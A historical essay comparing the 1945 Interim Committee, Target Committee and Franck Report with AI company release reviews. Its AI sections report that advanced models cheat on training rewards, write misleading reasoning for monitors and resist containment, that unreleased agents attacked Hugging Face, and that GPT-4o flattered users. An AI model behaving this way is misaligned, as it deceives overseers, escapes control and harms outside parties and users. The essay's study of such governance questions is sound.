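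Over lunch the others talked about showing Japan what the bomb could do without attacking a city. The evidence for this conversation is thin because Arneson's notes cover only the two formal sessions, which were an hour apart. The closest thing to a record is a letter Lawrence wrote to the physicist Karl Darrow on 17 August, eleven days after Hiroshima. According to Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Groves maintained that a demonstration would have to be an attack on "a real target of built-up structures", which would have differed little from the attack it was meant to replace.

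*The Interim Committee Report* attributes the suggestion of a demonstration to Lawrence himself. The group had several reasons for rejecting it. The bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners of war to the site, and the new weapon would lose its power to shock. It is hard to know how many of these reasons anyone raised at the time, because some come from later memoirs. The U.S. Army study takes the worry about prisoners from Byrnes's book and the worry about a dud from Stimson's 1947 article.

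That article, which a schools website reproduces as *The Decision To Use The Atomic Bomb* (2025), also says that the committee "carefully considered" a detailed warning and a demonstration in an uninhabited area. That phrase gives little hint that the members discussed the demonstration informally over lunch, though the subject spilled over into the afternoon and the committee asked the Scientific Panel to look at it again in June. Still, this was the nearest the committee came to weighing a real alternative, since a successful demonstration would have spared a city. Stimson, who had the standing to press for one, heard the idea and accepted the arguments against it. There was, then, something like a decision on the narrow choice between a demonstration and a city, though it was made on poor information. Oppenheimer, whose opinion counted for a great deal, said later that "we didn't know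 beans about the military situation in Japan".

The afternoon session opened with what Arneson recorded as "much discussion" of types of targets and their effects. Stimson then concluded, with general agreement, that the United States would give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make "a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible". Conant suggested a target that would satisfy both conditions: a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

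The formula let Stimson, who hated the bombing of civilians, think of the target as a factory, while the weapon's designers, who had built it to destroy light buildings by blast, could think of the houses. But workers live with their families, and Bernstein reads the formula as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The formula also bore little relation to the plan. Three days earlier the Target Committee had agreed to aim at the centre of the chosen city and disregard its small, outlying industrial areas. Groves had the plan but did not correct Stimson or Conant. Malloy blames both Groves's silence and Stimson's willingness to deceive himself. He also finds no sign that anyone asked how killing so many civilians would bring the Japanese government to surrender.

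The options that American planners had in view that spring were limited in the same way. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, following Groves's biographer Norris, lists six:

- using the bomb as a tactical weapon to support the invasion
- demonstrating it before observers
- demonstrating it against a military target
- attacking a military target
- attacking a city after a warning
- attacking a city without a warning

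All six are ways of using the bomb, and the list has no entry for leaving it unused.

### From 1 June to the last meeting

On 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, whose companies had built, supplied or run the project's plants. The executives reinforced the members' belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in the means of producing bombs. The same day the members agreed to a formal recommendation that Byrnes proposed. They advised Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. They added that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision".

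The committee was advising its own chairman, Stimson, who wrote in 1947 that he had reached the same conclusions independently. Its recommendation covered the date ("as soon as possible"), the kind of target (a war plant) and the question of warning. The members do not seem to have felt that anything was missing. Arthur Compton, who attended the 31 May meeting, recalled that it seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used".

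Stimson, the adviser with the strongest scruples about killing civilians, took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June. He also complained about the Air Force's bombing of Japanese cities. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", but he was also a little afraid that the Air Force would leave no city intact enough to give the new weapon "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood.

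By the committee's meeting of 21 June, the Franck Report had reached the War Department, and the Scientific Panel had answered that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The committee had asked the panel a narrow question. The panel's reply, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), begins by noting that the committee had asked about "the initial use of the new weapon". The committee sided with the panel and repeated its own advice of 1 June in slightly different words, which Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House* quotes. It advised that the bomb should hit a "dual target", a military installation or war plant next to "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage". The U.S. Army study later shortened this to "a military target surrounded by other buildings", which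 left the homes out of the official history.

The Truman Library holds notes of two further meetings, on 6 and 19 July. The second took place three days after the Trinity test and eighteen days before the bombing of Hiroshima. The test had weakened the main objection to a warning, but nobody raised the warning again, at least in the notes. Four members attended. According to *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), Harrison read out the cables about the test, and the group agreed to send Oppenheimer a letter of congratulations. It put off a paper by Bush and Conant on international control until after Potsdam. It then spent much of its time on a bill to create an atomic energy commission, which was the kind of work the committee had been set up to do. Members discussed whether four of the nine commissioners should be military officers, whether the administrator should earn 15,000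 dollars a year, and how to handle patents and censorship.

### Advice, display and tactics

Groves later said the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to make sure Americans and foreign leaders saw that the War Department had not decided alone. He said the public would know that a group "well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform" had reached the decisions.

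The remark deserves some suspicion because Stimson created the committee, and Groves was describing another man's motives after the event. The members also did real work on post-war policy, which they would have had little reason to do if the committee were only for show. They also had direct contact with the military. Groves argued against a demonstration at lunch on 31 May, and he was still proposing changes to the bill on 19 July. But the committee did serve the purpose Groves described. When critics attacked the bombing after the war, Stimson cited the committee's careful consideration as part of his defence in his 1947 article.

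In a 1978 article in *Polity*, Leon Sigal used the Interim Committee as a case study in the tactical use of committees. He argued that officials set up committees for political purposes within government as well as for advice. The person who creates a committee can influence the result without giving an order, by choosing its members and defining its task.

Much of the record of 1945 fits this. Most of the members were insiders, while Grew, Dooman and McCloy, who argued for other ways to bring about surrender, had no seats. The committee's official task left out the use of the bomb, and Groves kept the real aiming plan to himself. But it is not clear that Stimson meant to keep the question of use from the committee. He had no opponents on it to outmanoeuvre, and he was among the officials most troubled by what the bomb would do. A simpler explanation is that he chose people who knew about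 the project because very few others were allowed to know, and gave them post-war questions because he thought those were the open ones. A committee's membership and agenda can steer it away from a question even if nobody intends that.

The obvious objection is that the members could have asked whether to use the bomb if they had wanted to. They included the president's own representative, two university presidents and an Under Secretary of the Navy. At lunch on 31 May they discussed things that were not on the agenda, and Stimson let the visiting scientists tell their colleagues that they had "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject". Bard later dissented from the advice against a warning. Perhaps they all thought the bomb should be used and saw no point in a debate, in which case the agenda reflected their agreement rather than causing it.

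This objection is probably right about most of the members as individuals. It doesn't turn the committee's advice into a decision to use the bomb, because deciding whether to use it may have been no one's responsibility. If Arneson remembered correctly, the members had reason to leave the question to Stimson and Marshall, but when those two talked on 29 May, they discussed targets and warnings. The committee left the final choice of target to the military. But according to the U.S. Army study, Truman did not ask the military and naval staffs for their views on the bomb, as far as anyone knows, and they did not offer any. The planners of the war against Japan never took the weapon into account, because hardly any of them knew that it existed. Each group could reasonably suppose that another had dealt with the question. The members may therefore have kept silent because they agreed, or out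 of courtesy to the people they thought responsible, and we cannot tell which from the notes.

### Internal use and release reviews at AI companies

An AI company's safety review resembles the Interim Committee in that it considers how to release a model after the company has decided to build it. Reviewers who apply a safety framework mostly ask whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that the company has already trained and its staff may already be using.

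But the reviewers of a frontier AI model can refuse to approve its release. A rule that requires certain safeguards before release gives them a reason to refuse, and the Interim Committee had no such rule. How much this difference matters depends on whether companies follow the rule when it hurts their business, and several have weakened their pledges to pause.

The larger weakness is that a release review comes too late to control the first use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes several uses of unreleased models. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and another model, at OpenAI, helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound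 alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) attributes that attack to OpenAI's agents, and adds that California sued the company in November, calling it a "public nuisance". Unreleased models were therefore already affecting people outside the company, which is "use" in the sense that mattered in 1945, and no release review had approved it.

### The staff debate of November 2026

Mills found that many people inside AI companies, unlike the Interim Committee, are asking whether to go on. More than two dozen sources told her that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or to stop training new ones.

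Their reasons are technical. Companies improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but they told Mills that the most advanced models show less of it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

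A company that kept a model internal would still be using it to write code, do research and perhaps help build its successor, and some insiders imagine selling outsiders the benefits through products for business and science. This resembles the proposed demonstration of the bomb, a milder use that the planners of 1945 could discuss without questioning the project. But a halt to training would mean giving up the next model altogether, and nobody on the Interim Committee proposed anything equivalent in the spring of 1945.

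OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the first proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and it had delayed the early training of a recent model to do more work on security. Anthropic is right that a model can do harm without being released, as the Hugging Face case showed, and its answer moves the question back to training, when a company can still choose not to build the model. But its one example is a delay, OpenAI also spoke of pace, and neither company addressed the proposal to stop training.

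The heads of both companies have publicly supported limits on AI development. This is another departure from the war years, when, by Stimson's later account, no responsible official ever suggested to him that the bomb should go unused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which, according to Farrell, he argues that authoritarian governments such as China's must agree to slow down too. Because these limits depend partly on other people, a chief executive can support them without having to halt anything at his own company.

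The evidence about the staff needs some care because Mills's sources are anonymous, "many employees" is not a count, and Farrell's account of the debate rests on hers. The sources also complain that executives are out of touch with the risks and may put profit first, which suggests that the employees asking whether to stop can't act on the answer themselves. Historians can see what the Interim Committee left out of its discussions because Arneson wrote down what the members discussed. Outsiders have no such notes from the meetings at which AI executives approve the next training run, so they know that employees are asking whether to stop, but not whether anyone has raised the question with executives who could decide to do so.

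## The Target Committee and technical criteria

The Interim Committee advised dropping the bomb on a war plant among workers' houses, but the crews who flew to Japan followed the plan of the lower-ranking Target Committee. That committee held three sets of meetings between 27 April and 28 May 1945. Its members looked for the target where the bomb would do the most damage with the least risk of being wasted. They chose the centre of a large city, and their minutes contain no discussion of whether it was right to kill the people who lived there.

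### From a fleet to a city

Two years earlier, in May 1943, Bush's Military Policy Committee thought the best first target would be a Japanese fleet in the harbour at Truk, a base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others wanted the bomb to fall in deep water, so that the Japanese could not easily salvage it if it failed to explode. Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, finds no sign that concern for civilians influenced this preference. So even the preference for a military target began as a technical one. By contrast, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had warned in 1940 that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They suggested a depth charge near a naval base instead.

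The switch to cities came at Los Alamos. William Parsons, a Navy captain, ran the Ordnance Division there, which turned the physicists' calculations into a weapon that an aircraft could carry. In November 1943 his staff were working on five designs, some of them for use under water against ships. The physicists had calculated that a bomb exploding in the air would be "of negligible usefulness against ships", while one exploding under water might damage them up to two miles away. In December Oppenheimer decided that the division had taken on too many designs and recommended postponing the underwater work, which looked harder. Parsons resisted, then gave way early in 1944. Los Alamos apparently did not consult Washington about the change, but Washington wanted a usable bomb as soon as possible, and a bomb that exploded in the air was the quickest to build.

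The blast from an atomic bomb flattens light buildings over a wide area but does little to bunkers or warships. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the bomb would be dropped from about 30,000 feet and explode high enough to ruin "the maximum number of structures (dwellings and factories)". The crew had to fly that high to escape the explosion, but precise bombing from that height was difficult. The Air Forces usually made up for misses by sending more aircraft on more missions, which they could not do with a handful of very expensive bombs. Japanese cities were full of light buildings and very hard to miss. By December 1944 the only question left for Parsons was which city to bomb first.

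Some people at Los Alamos did object. In September 1944 Parsons reported to Groves that "some tender souls are appalled" at what the bomb might do, and that people in responsible positions had proposed a staged test in an American desert with foreign observers. Parsons thought the observers would be disappointed, because the test would not take place "one thousand feet over Times Square", where they could see the destruction of people and buildings. Oppenheimer agreed with him. The moral question had come up seven months before the Target Committee first met, and Parsons and Oppenheimer, who both attended its second meeting, had already dismissed it.

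### The three meetings

The committee first met at the Pentagon on 27 April. Groves attended the start, and his deputy, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, ran most of the meeting. The scientists included the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney. According to the notes that Wellerstein quotes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the members wanted "large urban areas of not less than 3 miles in diameter" that had high strategic value and lay in the more populated parts of Japan between Tokyo and Nagasaki. The crew would have to aim by sight rather than radar, so the weather had to be good.

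Seventeen places met this description well enough for the members to study them. The Air Forces were destroying Japan's cities so fast, with the aim of "not leaving one stone lying on the other", that few might be left by August. Tokyo was already "practically rubble". Hiroshima was the largest untouched city not on the bombers' priority list. Someone, probably Groves, marked Hiroshima first, Kyoto second and Yokohama third on the list that went to the Air Forces' target staff the next day.

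The second meeting took place in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) reproduces the minutes. Four officers and eight scientists attended the opening session, among them Parsons and his deputy Norman Ramsey, and two more physicists came in to discuss the height of the explosion. No diplomat or expert on Japan attended. The members worked through eleven topics in detail. They calculated, for instance, that a bomb would damage a quarter less ground if it exploded 40 per cent too low or only 14 per cent too high, so it was safer to set the fuse low.

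The planners were equally careful about weather. Each mission would have three possible targets, with a spotter aircraft over each, and they put the chance of waiting more than two weeks for a clear day at 2 per cent. If the crew could not see the city, they were to bring the bomb back unless the aircraft was in trouble or the drop had to happen that day.

The list of cities came from Joyce Stearns, the scientist who represented the Air Force, according to Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015). Stearns had looked for important targets in an urban area more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively and that nobody was likely to attack before August. He found five that the Air Forces were willing to reserve:

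- Kyoto, graded AA: a city of a million people to which industries were moving as other cities burned
- Hiroshima, graded AA: an army depot and port, with hills that might focus the blast
- Yokohama, graded A: an untouched industrial city, but with the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan
- Kokura Arsenal, graded A: one of the country's largest arms works, with a city around it
- Niigata, graded B: a port with oil refineries that was becoming more important

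The members recommended the first four in that order. They wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. Kyoto suited these aims because it was an intellectual centre, and the members thought its people were "more highly intelligent" and so quicker to grasp what the weapon meant. Hiroshima suited them because the bomb might destroy a large fraction of the city.

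At its last meeting, at the Pentagon on 28 May, the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. OSTI counts Kokura Arsenal as a fourth choice. Yokohama was no longer on the list, and American bombers burned it the next day. The members left the exact aiming point to the crews. They preferred the middle of the city to the factories on its outskirts because an inaccurate bomb aimed at a suburban factory might miss the city, and because the outskirts had fewer light buildings to destroy.

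### A city and a base under the same criteria

The effect of these criteria is clearest if we apply them to Hiroshima and to an isolated naval base of the kind the planners had favoured in 1943.

| Criterion | Hiroshima | Isolated naval base |
|---|---|---|
| Urban area more than three miles across | Passes | Fails, because there is no city around it |
| Blast would damage it effectively | Passes, with many light buildings and hills that might focus the blast | Doubtful, because blast does little to warships and bunkers |
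| Little damage before August | Passes, since the Air Forces would reserve it | Passes if other aircraft leave it alone |
| Crew can see it and hit it | Passes in clear weather, and a bad miss still hits the city | Visible in clear weather, but a bad miss wastes the bomb |
| Psychological effect | Strong | Weak, with few people there to see it |

The base fails the first criterion, which rules it out regardless of the others. None of the criteria concerns civilian deaths. The members considered the inhabitants only as an audience for the bomb, so a large population made a city a better target. If they had ranked targets by the proportion of soldiers among the likely dead, the base would have come first and Kyoto close to last.

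The size of the target mattered because the bomb might miss its aiming point. In a city three miles across, a bomb aimed at the centre could miss by a mile and a half, or 7,920 feet, and still explode over buildings. Kokura Arsenal measured 4,100 by 2,000 feet, so a bomb aimed at its centre would land outside if it missed by more than 1,000 feet to the side. The committee kept the arsenal on the list because a city surrounded it. Members agreed that any "small and strictly military objective" should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in effect a town, so that bad aim would not waste the weapon.

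According to the radio station WFDD, the first list also included a remote military installation and a demonstration over Tokyo Bay, but the committee dropped both because they would not show the world the bomb's power. According to the May minutes, the committee ruled out small military targets because the bomb might miss. In both accounts, the members were worried about an unimpressive or wasted bomb.

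The committee's minutes record one question that its members considered beyond their authority. They discussed bombing the emperor's palace in Tokyo, declined to recommend it, and agreed that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy". They did not treat the destruction of a city as a question for those authorities. They also considered sending fire bombers immediately after the explosion, when the city's firefighters would probably be unable to respond. They preferred to wait a day, partly because of radioactive clouds and partly so that photographs could show the bomb's own damage before the fires obscured it.

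Officers and scientists whose job was to plan a bombing mission can reasonably say that its morality was for others to judge, but by applying their technical rule they decided the moral question anyway. The rule also rested partly on a mistake. In February 1945 Penney advised against using the bomb under water because he thought the case for attacking large warships that way was weak. In 1946 an American test showed that an underwater explosion was highly effective against them, even in shallow water. Knowing this in May 1945 would have made little difference, because Los Alamos had stopped developing an underwater bomb more than a year earlier.

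### Marshall's different starting point

The day after the last meeting, while McCloy took notes, Marshall urged Stimson to bomb a naval installation first and give warnings after that. He said the Americans should keep their "record of warning clear" to offset the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force". Neither man had seen the Target Committee's recommendations. The minutes of its May meeting had gone only to the offices of Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons.

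History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* describes Marshall as the only high official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities are on record from before Hiroshima, which is slightly too strong. On 16 May Stimson told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible to the use of any new weapons", and on 25 May one of his aides drafted a public statement in which the target was to be military, "like a naval base if possible". But Marshall was more specific than Stimson, and because he was the country's most senior soldier, nobody could dismiss his doubts as sentimental.

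Stimson and Marshall discussed the targets in Stimson's office on 30 May. Stimson struck Kyoto off the list, and Groves noted afterwards that neither man had approved any of the three cities. What they said about military bases is unknown, because Stimson wrote in his diary only that they discussed the use of the bomb "very thoroughly". By 13 June Groves was offering Marshall a choice of Kokura, Hiroshima and Niigata. Marshall preferred Kokura, "primarily for reasons other than those presented in our description". Malloy thinks he meant the arsenal, which was the closest to a purely military target still available. By then Marshall was applying his own criteria to the committee's list.

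Malloy suspects that the design of the bomb limited what Stimson and Marshall could ask for more than anything else. It made a military base a poor target, though not an impossible one. In 1943 physicists had estimated that an explosion above a fleet would produce lethal radiation out to two-thirds of a mile. Marshall could still have had the naval target he wanted if he and Stimson had been willing to accept less destruction than the bomb could cause in a city.

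### Had firebombing settled the matter already?

Many historians would give the committee's criteria less weight, because American bombers were already burning cities. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed as many as 100,000 people. Walker wrote in his 1990 survey that the atomic attacks were "a logical extension of the rationales developed for terror bombing with conventional weapons".

Malloy replies that the American air force turned to deliberate area bombing only in late 1944 and early 1945, when Parsons and his staff had already designed their bomb for use on a city. Malloy adds that Marshall and Stimson would not have been objecting in May if the fire raids had removed all scruples. Both points are good, although British bombers had been attacking German cities for years, so the idea of a city as a target was familiar at Los Alamos in 1944. Malloy also accepts that the fire raids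 almost certainly made it easier for the Interim Committee to agree to the plan. The design of the weapon better explains why the planners gave up on bases, but the fire raids help to explain why so few people objected to bombing cities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies also judge a finished product by criteria, and those criteria can leave out something important. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them absurdly. The company withdrew the update three days later and published a post-mortem on 2 May, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

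In its post-mortem, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had generally looked good, as had the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before a launch, said the new version's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the good A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead.

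None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Staff had discussed the risk for some time but had not asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse in training, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If so, the A/B test had the same weakness, since the same preference would raise a flattering model's scores.

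This resembles the Target Committee's work in one respect: nobody was measuring what turned out to matter. But the people at OpenAI who approved the update had been warned and could have waited, and they chose to trust the numbers. That is closer to a poor decision than to drift. FXStreet's word "ignored" is a little harsh, because "slightly off" is a vague complaint and the testers who had doubts were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. Willison (2025), a software developer, points out that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already been through five major updates. Outsiders heard about the testers' doubts this time because the launch went wrong. They would need to know what testers thought of the successful updates to judge how much weight such doubts deserve.

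Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it does with other safety risks. That closes the gap the company had just discovered, but it will help with the next gap only if managers also listen to testers who cannot yet identify what bothers them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

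The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was about what a written criterion meant. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it took a "precautionary approach" and added safeguards against misuse, according to Fortune (2026).

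The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required more than that. A model with high cyber capability also needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The charge had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, had since January required large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning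 in the safety report released with the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That argument is the strongest part of the criticism, and it holds even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that interprets its rule when a finished model is ready to release has an interest in finding that the rule allows the release.

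OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy is also less certain than it sounds. The company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work. In the model's system card, OpenAI advertises "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", although a person can steer the model while it works, so this may fall short of autonomy as the framework defines it. OpenAI assumed without proof that the model had crossed the cybersecurity threshold, but concluded without a definitive test that it had not crossed the autonomy threshold. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the conclusion about autonomy meant that OpenAI did not have to apply the additional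 safeguards.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law or that the model did any harm. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The company's reviewers did consider whether the safeguards applied, whereas civilian deaths were not on the Target Committee's agenda. Because the framework was public, outsiders could check OpenAI's reading of it within days of the release.

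## The Franck Report and the limits of expert advice

The Interim Committee and the Target Committee worked on questions that officials had set, but the Franck Report was unsolicited. Arthur Compton told the Met Lab, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, what the Interim Committee had concluded on 1 June 1945. Seven of the laboratory's scientists then formed a committee under James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power. On 11 June they finished a secret sixteen-page paper advising the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

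The signatories knew the project well. Glenn Seaborg had helped discover plutonium. Leo Szilard had been among the scientists who warned the government in 1939. Joyce Stearns had brought the Target Committee its list of cities a month earlier. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote the draft, later said that the emphasis on the "non-use" of the bomb came from Franck and Szilard.

### The argument of 11 June

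*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) starts from the claim that the secret of the bomb would not last. British scientists already knew the basic science, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Russian scientists had understood the essentials by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not make the United States safe, because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and a rival that feared being outgunned would have a reason to strike first.

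The only protection the scientists could think of besides international control was to scatter the country's industry and people so thinly that no area of 500 square miles would be worth destroying. They knew how hard that would be, and raised it to show what the country would face without an agreement.

The scientists thought other governments would want an agreement too, since the Russians would dread losing Moscow as much as Americans would dread losing their own cities. The obstacle was mistrust, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. A government that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish it. Without an agreement, the scientists expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years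 to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

They therefore proposed to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance then founding the organisation of that name, in a desert or on a barren island. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The scientists thought bombing Japan afterwards might be acceptable if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to the Japanese to surrender or evacuate a particular region.

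The Franck Report also had a more hard-headed argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible. The Manhattan Project had spent about three years making nuclear explosive from scarce materials in huge and costly plants. A new stage, which would convert common forms of uranium and thorium into explosive, could supply a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, other countries should have to guess whether the "thing does work". On this reasoning, even a demonstration would be a mistake.

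The scientists made one exception. If the public would not pay for further work without seeing the bomb, delay could be harmful, because leaks might start other countries racing while the American programme was starved of money. Their advice therefore depended on two forecasts:

| What the leaders expect | What to do with the first bombs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement on control is possible | Hold a demonstration, and consider using the bomb on Japan only afterwards | A surprise attack would destroy trust |
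| No agreement is likely, but public money will continue | Neither use nor demonstrate the bomb yet | Delay adds to the American lead |
| No agreement is likely, and the money depends on a demonstration | Hold a demonstration early | Leaks could start a race for which the country was not preparing |

None of these cases leads to a surprise attack on a city. The scientists accepted that such an attack might save American lives, but thought that other countries' horror and loss of confidence might outweigh the gain.

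The Franck Report also answered two objections. The first was that scientists who had started the project could hardly object to using its product. The report replied that they had hurried because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. The second was that Congress and the public would demand a return on the money spent. The report pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that polls showed Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war. It argued that people would understand that a government might prepare a weapon only for an extreme emergency, and that the plants could also produce power in peacetime. The comparison with gas is only partly convincing, because the government had not secretly spent two billion dollars on gas that it then had to justify to Congress.

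The scientists' most important request was that "the supreme political and military leadership" weigh the arguments for and against early use, rather than leave the matter to "military tacticians alone". This was close to asking for a decision in the strict sense.

### What the censor changed

The public first read the paper in an altered form. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify it, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy. Manhattan Project officials demanded eight changes, which Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared with the original. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that grew out of Franck's committee, printed the censored text in May 1946. Among other things, the officials:

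- cut the sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, and the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of agreement
- changed a comparison with the rocket bomb from "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times, probably because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb
- removed references to thorium, a metal whose world supply Groves was secretly trying to secure
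- replaced "military tacticians alone" with "considerations, merely, of military tactics"
- cut the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy.

They also blotted out one sentence in the passage about Germany with typed x's and ink. Wellerstein found an original copy in 2014 and managed to read the sentence. The scientists had feared that a surprise attack might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

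Only the changes about thorium and the hydrogen bomb had an obvious technical motive. Wellerstein thinks the others were mostly political, which seems right, since a sentence comparing the United States with Germany contained no secret. The officials who received the paper in 1945 had the full text, so the censorship cannot explain why the argument failed then. It did affect the later debate. When Stimson published his defence in February 1947, the public version of the scientists' case lacked some of its strongest sentences, although it still included the recommendation against a surprise attack.

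### From Chicago to the Scientific Panel

Franck took the paper to Washington on 12 June and asked to see Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of the capital. Franck left the paper with an assistant, and it is unclear whether Stimson saw it. Rabinowitch remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The scientists could write to Washington, or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

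Compton added a covering letter that weakened the paper's effect. He complained that the scientists had not taken account of the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought they had overlooked that, if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. The first complaint is not quite fair, because they had mentioned saving American lives and argued that other harms might outweigh it. The second is a serious reply. Franck's group wanted to prevent a nuclear war by keeping other countries' trust, but Compton thought the sight of a destroyed city might do more to prevent one.

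Compton had brought the Interim Committee's conclusions to Chicago and forwarded the Chicago scientists' objections to Washington with his own criticism of them. He also sat on the Scientific Panel, which the Interim Committee now asked for advice.

Oppenheimer signed the panel's one-page answer, dated 16 June, for all four members. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces it in full. The panel recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the United States had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might use them in this war, and inviting suggestions on cooperation. It reported that the members' scientific colleagues disagreed about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted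 to save American lives by using the bomb at once, and believed this would also improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon.

The panel's views were closer to those of the second group. Its members could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", so they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems raised by atomic power.

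That disclaimer does not fit easily with the advice before it. The four physicists could judge how bright an explosion would be and what it would destroy, but whether seeing it would make the Japanese government surrender was a question about politics in Tokyo, on which they had just said they were not experts. Franck's group had begun with a similar disclaimer, that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and for that reason they asked the country's leaders to study the question. The panel instead stated a conclusion that made further study seem unnecessary.

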